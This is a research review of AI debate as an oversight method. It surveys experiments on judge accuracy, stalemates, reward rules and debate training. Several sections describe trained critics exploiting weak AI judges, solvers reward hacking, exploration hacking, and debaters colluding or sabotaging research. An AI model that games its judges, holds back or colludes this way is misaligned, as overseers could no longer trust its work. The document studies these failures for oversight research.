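Claims based on experience make it harder to rely on debate to favour the correct side. Before anyone had filmed a slinky, a debater with a good feel for springs might have predicted its behaviour correctly but been unable to answer a plausible objection. A debater who predicted it wrongly might have faced no objection, because nobody could explain what the spring would do.

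## Testing whether the verdicts are true

Experimenters can measure how often the correct side wins a debate if they know the right answers and the judges do not. They therefore have to use questions with known answers, although debate is meant to help with questions that nobody has settled. The judge also has to lack some knowledge or ability that the debaters have, to stand in for a person supervising a more capable AI system.

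### What a test needs

The simplest way to make a judge ignorant is to hide a text, as Michael and colleagues did with science-fiction stories. The experiment with fictional continents, *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, hid an invented text, so an AI judge could not have seen it in training. Other experimenters let the judge see everything but choose a less capable one, such as a small model judging a program that a larger model wrote, or ask people about subjects in which they have no training.

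The judge's accuracy means little without a comparison. A judge who guesses between two answers is right 50% of the time. Comparing debate with judges who answer the same questions without help shows what the debate adds, and a comparison with consultancy, where one consultant argues for an answer unopposed, shows what the opponent adds. In the usual version of consultancy, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant also scores 50%. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, which may teach a system to mislead people even if nobody asked it to.

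This version is easier to beat than a real adviser, because an AI system would normally argue for the answer it thinks is right. In "open consultancy", the consultant chooses its own answer, so a judge can match its accuracy by believing everything it says. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A language model that was right about three of the four was available to help. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

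Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn each. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a related comparison, double consultancy, the judge hears two consultants who argue for different answers without replying to each other. This separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used double consultancy as a baseline for trained debaters. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that researchers learn little about other oversight methods from experiments designed around debate.

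Experimenters also need to know what each judge believed before the debate. A judge who is right 85% of the time both before and after has not become more accurate on average. Asking each judge before and after the debate also shows how many correct beliefs judges gave up.

### The first studies

Nineteen people took part in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Before each debate about a hidden story, the judge gave a probability for each answer. In 91% of debates, these probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so judges started with almost no idea which answer was right.

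Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = .04). Some questions had doubtful answers, so even a perfect judge might have reached only about 92.5% accuracy.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time.

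Khan and colleagues had people and AI models judge their debates about hidden stories. According to *debate simulation*, a project page that summarises their results, AI judges were 76% accurate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

Some of this gain may come from the debaters finding the right passage for the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judges could see everything the debaters saw but were weaker models.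 Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on those tasks, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### How a stalemate shows in the data

Most experiments force the judge to pick an answer, which hides stalemates. A judge who settles 60% of debates correctly and tosses a coin for the other 40% scores 80% on average, the same as a judge who reaches a firm opinion every time and is wrong in one debate out of five.

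To tell these judges apart, experimenters can look for final probabilities near 50%, for judges of the same debate who split evenly, or for opinions that do not change. Each sign can have other causes. For example, an opinion may stay the same because the judge was right from the start.

Michael and colleagues recorded the judge's probability after every round, and measured how much information a debate conveyed by

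log₂(final probability of the correct answer / initial probability)

Human debates conveyed 0.09 bits per round on average, human consultancies 0.01 and AI debates 0.00. Judges were still right in most of the AI debates. An average near zero doesn't necessarily mean a stalemate, because large gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a judge moves from 50% to 90% confidence in an answer on each of four questions and is right about three of them. The judge gains 0.85 bits on each of the three and loses 2.32 on the fourth, for an average gain of 0.06.

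Many of the probabilities in AI debates were between 50% and 60%, which is better evidence of stalemates. But these figures include every round, so some come from debates that later reached a clear result.

Michael and colleagues note that the best strategy for both sides might produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow. They hoped that the judge would then report being unsure instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer. This requires judges to know when they are unsure, but judges who were at least 95% confident after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

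### People with firm views about COVID-19

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges with strong opinions, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics.

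GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, took part in three rounds where they could ask questions, and then answered again. The results cover 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
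| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 10 points overall and by 15 among mainstream judges. The gap of about 5 points among sceptics was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, and its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. Judges of either kind who began with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

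Mainstream judges changed their answer in 24% of debates, from wrong to right in about 15% and from right to wrong in about 9%. In another 20%, they were wrong throughout. These last cases could include both stalemates and debates in which the judge preferred the worse argument.

The confidence ratings help a little. Rahman and colleagues scored them by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, so the ratings after debates were only slightly more informative than that.

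AI judges did about as well as people. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debates, and up to 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it the background and beliefs of the human participants. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so the judge was not weaker than the debaters. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 70.7% after debates, 19 points higher than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so their findings about people with firm views rest on one subject.

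### Critics of code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues removed both the hidden text and the obligation to defend a wrong answer. In their version, a model called the proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, which is the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, solution and arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. Open consultancy uses the same setup without the critic.

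The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Test cases or a stored answer show whether each solution is right. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

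The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, how many points debate gained over consultancy, and how often the judge worked through the solution itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
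| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, and the differences in the last two are not. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A critic could point to an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could try that input.

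Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Both conditions failed together, so we can't tell from these data which one matters more. There were also only five pairings, and with a simpler judge prompt the first gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

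Further argument made almost no difference. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the rebuttals. Almost all the benefit came from a single independent criticism, so these results provide little support for longer exchanges, at least when the aim is to label one answer.

The results also suggest that a flaw too hard for either debater to find would tend to appear in the data as agreement followed by a wrong verdict, with no sign of a stalemate. The critic's mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong solutions, and in the successful pairings the judge was about as accurate as the critic.

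### People improved and most AI judges did not

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human and AI judges on the same material. The material covers ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each development has ten pairs of statements, and each pair contains one true statement and one false one.

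About half of the judges started with a false general belief that made the false statements more attractive. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably be wrong about how the United States regulated them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. It had no source to quote that the judge could not see.

The human experiments involved 507 people in five conditions, and each person judged only one case. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With consultancy, accuracy was almost unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

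The rise in accuracy is better established than debate's advantage over consultancy. The final percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in four. The debate group also started ten percentage points lower, so it had more room to improve.

The confidence ratings suggest that many debates left people undecided. Across the debate and group conditions, 61% of verdicts after the debate were correct. Among the 28% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct. Only about 56% of the rest must therefore have been correct, which is not much better than guessing.

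Combining several people's verdicts in a vote that gave more weight to more confident members raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges were much more accurate at the start, probably because their training data contained the facts. The judges in the table had no assigned belief.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
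|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are significant at the usual 5% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancies, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041), so its fall may have more to do with how it reacts to persuasion than with debate.

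The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. But the researchers told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, so the test may partly measure how the model resolves conflicting instructions.

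A split verdict is worth recording because a rule that requires consensus can remove the evidence of a stalemate without settling the question. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority gave way 54% of the time and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The researchers created the initial disagreement by giving the judges different beliefs, so these results do not show how often debates end in a split.

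### Why the results differ

Debate helped most clearly when it gave the judge information it could not otherwise get. Khan's AI judges could not see the story and started near 50%, so one well-chosen quotation could decide the question. The AI judges in the October 2026 study already knew most of the answers, and the debate gave them a fluent argument for a false statement.

Hidden information is not essential, though. Elasky and colleagues let their judges see everything, but Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight on its own. A critic could point it to an inconsistency, which was much easier to check than the puzzle was to solve.

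The judge's ability also matters. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. This fits Gemma's collapse, and perhaps Claude Sonnet 4's decline, since the debater was a stronger Claude model. It does not explain why people improved, since the gap between their knowledge of these subjects and the debater's was presumably the largest. But people differ from language models in other ways, and the October study did not directly vary the gap in ability.

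Starting accuracy also affects the size of the gain. People improved by 16 points from 41% in the October study and by 7 points from 63% in the COVID-19 study. Because the starting points differ, these figures do not show that one form of debate works better.

### Arguments that neither side can check

None of these studies tests a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. In the story experiments, an honest debater could read the whole text and quote the decisive passage. The COVID-19 debaters had reference sources, and a single failed test can prove a program wrong. Elasky and colleagues state that the problem of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their experiment.

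Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closer by training small language models under the rules of prover-estimator debate. But they write that they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws, and that their debates were too shallow for many of the cases where obfuscation arises. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, more likely because the models were too weak for the task than because of a hidden flaw, which would be expected to have the same effect. The estimator had the full story in front of it, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the main claim.

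The physics debates that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 therefore remain the main practical evidence. No later experiment appears to have deliberately produced such arguments to measure how often they defeat an honest debater. The usual test questions, which offer a choice between two answers about a short story, also give debaters little opportunity to make them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that debate will be most useful where AI systems can recursively explore a large and complex space of possible outputs, and these questions do not provide one.

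Experimenters could easily miss the problem in ordinary accuracy figures. Suppose dishonest debaters produced an unanswerable argument in 10% of debates, and judges guessed at random in those debates. Accuracy would fall from 84% to about 81%. An experimenter would need roughly 2,000 debates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, but Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates.

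Barnes prefers smaller experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and would test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline. OpenAI's target in 2019 was more than 90% accuracy, which human judges did not reach in any of these studies.

Pfau has proposed a test with known answers in which good evidence may be hard to find. The question is whether a given textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater may present a different, correct proof, so the absence of mistakes does not show that the proof is the textbook's. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

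## Training debaters on the verdicts

Most experiments so far have not trained the debaters on the verdicts. In such training, each verdict becomes a reward, and debaters learn to do whatever has earned the most reward, including exploiting the judge's rule for stalemates.

### What a stalemate pays

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth 0. A liar who argues plainly wins 10% of the time. If the liar instead makes an argument too large for anyone to check, they reach a stalemate 80% of the time and lose the rest.

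The rule for stalemates also affects honest critics, such as the debater in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Suppose this debater wins 50% of the time by keeping quiet about the flaw. Raising it has a 10% chance of confusing the judge and causing a stalemate. If the judge is not confused, the debater wins 55% of the time.

| What happens at a stalemate | Liar's average reward for the huge argument (0.10 for arguing plainly) | Critic's average reward for raising the flaw (0.50 for keeping quiet) |
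|---|---|---|
| The disputed argument wins | 0.80 | 0.495 |
| The challenger wins | 0 | 0.595 |
| Each debater gets half a point | 0.40 | 0.545 |
| Neither debater gets anything | 0 | 0.495 |
| The debate is left out of training | 0.08 | 0.545 |

The last row assumes a common type of training, which reinforces a move only if it gets more than the debater's average reward. Leaving out a debate then has the same effect as giving each debater its average reward.

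Splitting the point in a stalemate makes the expected reward for the huge argument four times that for arguing plainly. Awarding no points removes that advantage, but it also makes the critic slightly better off keeping quiet. A debater who is certain to lose also gives up nothing by confusing the judge, and can deprive an honest opponent of a win.

Letting the challenger win looks best in the table only because the table leaves out honest proposers with long arguments, who would lose.

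Leaving stalemates out of training gives both debaters the right incentive, but a weak one. If the huge argument always caused a stalemate, the liar would get the same reward for it as for arguing plainly. The debaters would also learn nothing from the questions that produce stalemates, which may be the ones where people most need help.

A judge can create a draw without declaring one. In the discussion of Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Kosoy suggested that the judge give each answer a probability, p₁ and p₂, and that the debaters receive rewards of p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁. Both rewards are zero whenever the probabilities are equal, whether the judge gives each answer 50% or finds neither believable and gives each 10%. Zero is halfway between the best and worst possible rewards, so a debater who expects to lose gains by leaving the judge equally doubtful of both answers.

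Debaters can also draw by giving the same answer. Demski pointed out that two copies of one network may agree long before their answer is right. Shah suggested discarding matching answers and sampling new ones, or rewarding variety early in training and gradually removing that reward. Demski thought resampling might work if the debaters stayed on the same question. If they moved on to another, they would get no training on questions where the model confidently repeats a mistake.

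Demski's own scoring, which rewards each convincing rebuttal, has a different problem. If a debater can always find a convincing false rebuttal, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by making the other lose more. A debater that doesn't trust its opponent then does best to resign immediately. But honest debaters also concede as soon as they have no valid objection. Developers therefore can't tell from an early concession whether the debaters are honest, and early concessions leave few long debates to learn from.

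### Credit for lying less

Barnes and colleagues had not resolved how training would change if judges were told to assume that one debater is perfectly honest. A reward for complete honesty may be too rare for debaters to learn from. Suppose a debater makes 20 independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being false, and gets a reward only if all 20 are true. It would get the reward about once in a million debates. If it improved until each claim had only a 40% chance of being false, it would get the reward about once in 27,000 debates. In a training run of 1,000 debates, it would probably get no reward either way, so training could not reinforce the improvement. If the judge instead checked one claim at random and gave a reward of 1 if it was true, the same improvement would raise the average reward from 0.5 to 0.6.

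Debate falls between these two cases. An opponent can find some lies that a random check would miss, but a debater who lies less may still lose if the judge treats any lie as decisive. How much credit the debater gets for lying less then depends on how often the opponent finds a lie and on how the judge rules when both debaters have lied.

### The first training experiments

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training debaters raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, and that training consultants did not produce a similar gain. An earlier attempt to train debaters, at Anthropic in 2023, had produced no significant increase. The debaters in both projects had to defend assigned answers, so training could teach them to argue better but not to choose better answers.

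In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which describes an experiment where the debater chose its own answer. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge's verdict serves as the training reward. Reward hacking means getting high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

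They trained a debater of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The debater started slightly below this score but soon surpassed it.

In each debate, Alice solves the problem and Bob criticises the solution. The same model plays both roles. The judge, which never sees the correct answer, then gives eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six are in her favour, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

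Kenton and colleagues compared this with training Alice on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training her on the known correct answers. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of known answers:

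(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only about two percentage points and comes from four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The results after accuracy peaked matter more, because developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when it has peaked and training should stop. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell while her rewards kept rising. One form of reward hacking appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not fall.

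### Why accuracy stopped rising

With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. To see whether the debaters were still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched saved versions of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later opponents. Both improved at first, but neither showed consistent signs of improving after accuracy levelled off.

The researchers don't know why accuracy levelled off below what the model achieved with known answers, but a separate test suggests one possible limit. They trained Bob on solutions from a fixed Alice and based his rewards on the correct answers. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. Recognizing a wrong answer was therefore not enough to convince the judge that it was wrong, perhaps because the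 judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

The rules of the debate may have made this harder. Only the final answer counted, and a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. A judge who accepted Bob's criticism of one step might therefore still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. Recursion is meant to avoid this by letting a small disputed claim decide the debate. The experiment did not use recursion, so it provides little evidence about whether training would produce obfuscated arguments.

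Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and neither did runs with a critic that did not learn. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. But an experiment they cite, which simulated training by selecting the best of many sampled responses, found that optimising the critic as well as the solver added little.

### Critics that exploit the judge

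Training also taught Bob to exploit the judge. In early runs without a limit on the length of critiques, he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs. To fix this, the researchers asked Bob to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for writing more, but they did not limit the length of his private reasoning.

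Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their 150-word limit is one such restriction, but it may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

Telling Bob to be honest did not solve the problem. In most runs, the researchers instructed him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only mistakes that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and a Bob told to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way. Bob's reward was always 1 minus Alice's, so he gained nothing by admitting she was right.

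Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if Bob lies. They compare him to a lawyer who has to argue one side as strongly as possible, and developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. But false criticism can affect Alice's training if the judge believes it. Bob also has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might make.

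An additional round, in which Alice could reply to Bob, helped with a weakened judge but not with the normal one. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge stayed reliable longest when Alice could reply, and Alice's accuracy then nearly matched what it was with the normal judge and no reply.

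The experiment also offers some reassurance about the worry from 2020. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers, but rewarded her as before. She learned to ignore the instruction after about 20% of training, and with debate her peak accuracy was close to normal. She could earn more reward for each additional problem she got right, so she didn't have to become honest about everything first. But the researchers did not test a habit of lying learned in training, which is harder to override than an instruction. When they told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training.

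A separate project, published in July 2026, trained the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, its solver also became more accurate, but its critic learned to make spurious criticisms and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. Accuracy can still improve in these conditions because training favours correct solutions as long as the judge rejects them less often than wrong ones.

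Kenton and colleagues point out that the other project's model could already solve and judge most of its problems. They think the other team therefore limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement. Their own model still had to learn to solve the problems and criticise solutions. The two projects also used different models and judges, so the comparison does not show why exploitation got worse in only one.

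### A safety case built on debate

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, an AI company uses a system slightly more capable than people to do AI research, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research by producing false results.

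One copy of the system advises developers but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible, so neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
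2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. That fraction stays small in use, because the company keeps debating the system's answers and retraining it.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The second claim depends most directly on resolving stalemates. Buhl and colleagues want debate to give the same answers as a judge who has considered every possible argument. Such a judge would eventually find the false step in an obfuscated argument, but an ordinary debate may not. The third claim depends on the same rewards, so the system would keep learning to exploit a bad rule for stalemates after release.

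The fourth claim relies on the error rate from the others. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in one run and needs at least 30 bad ones to sabotage the research. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance of successful sabotage is less than one in a million. At 3%, it is about one half. Independence matters because an average error rate of 1% could also mean 99 flawless runs and one in which every action is bad.

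Before using the final paper, the company has it debated several times by a version of the system trained to check work. The paper must pass every time. This protects against a lie that passes one debate by luck, but it also rejects some sound papers. A sound paper that passes each debate 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of passing ten in a row.

### Why training has to explore enough

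The first claim requires evidence that the system has not avoided strategies that would have earned more reward. Buhl and colleagues call this "exploration hacking". For example, a critic might never use a strong objection because success would train it to use that objection again. The judge would then see a stalemate even though the critic could have exposed a flaw.

Rewards that have stopped rising do not rule this out. In the DeepMind experiment, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, although the same model reached 77% when trained on known answers. Nothing suggests the model was deliberately holding back, but the gap shows that training can level off before the model reaches its best accuracy.

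Buhl and colleagues propose several tests. Developers could hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward does not fall much, this is some evidence that it had not been avoiding better strategies. Developers could also sample many responses from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. But the researchers say they do not yet know how to get reliable guarantees, and call this a major gap in the safety case.

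### What has changed since the sketch

The second claim now has stronger theoretical support. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which its inventors had not yet published. They have since proved that it removes the reward for obfuscation, and the protocol from October 2026 extends this protection to individual questions.

Both results still require stable arguments for honest debaters to earn a useful reward. Buhl and colleagues had hoped that later protocols might not need stability, but the lower bound on human rulings proved in October 2026 makes this less likely. Buhl and colleagues expected unstable questions to return no answer, which would be safe but make the system less useful.

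The training experiments support part of the first claim, since DeepMind trained a large model through debate without its accuracy collapsing. But they weaken the assumption that the judge's errors are small enough to ignore. Buhl and colleagues expected random errors to average out and worried about systematic ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that a model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic learned to exploit systematic errors in every setup they tried, and that critics did too when allowed to write at length.

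Debate also works only if both debaters try to win. Two debaters that already shared a harmful goal could agree not to expose each other, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to begin training before a model is misaligned enough to collude with its opponent.

A low error rate may not be enough even if all these assumptions hold. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among several winning arguments to influence what else the judge learns, without making the verdict wrong. Buhl and colleagues recognised that the research papers could similarly mislead their readers without containing a false statement.
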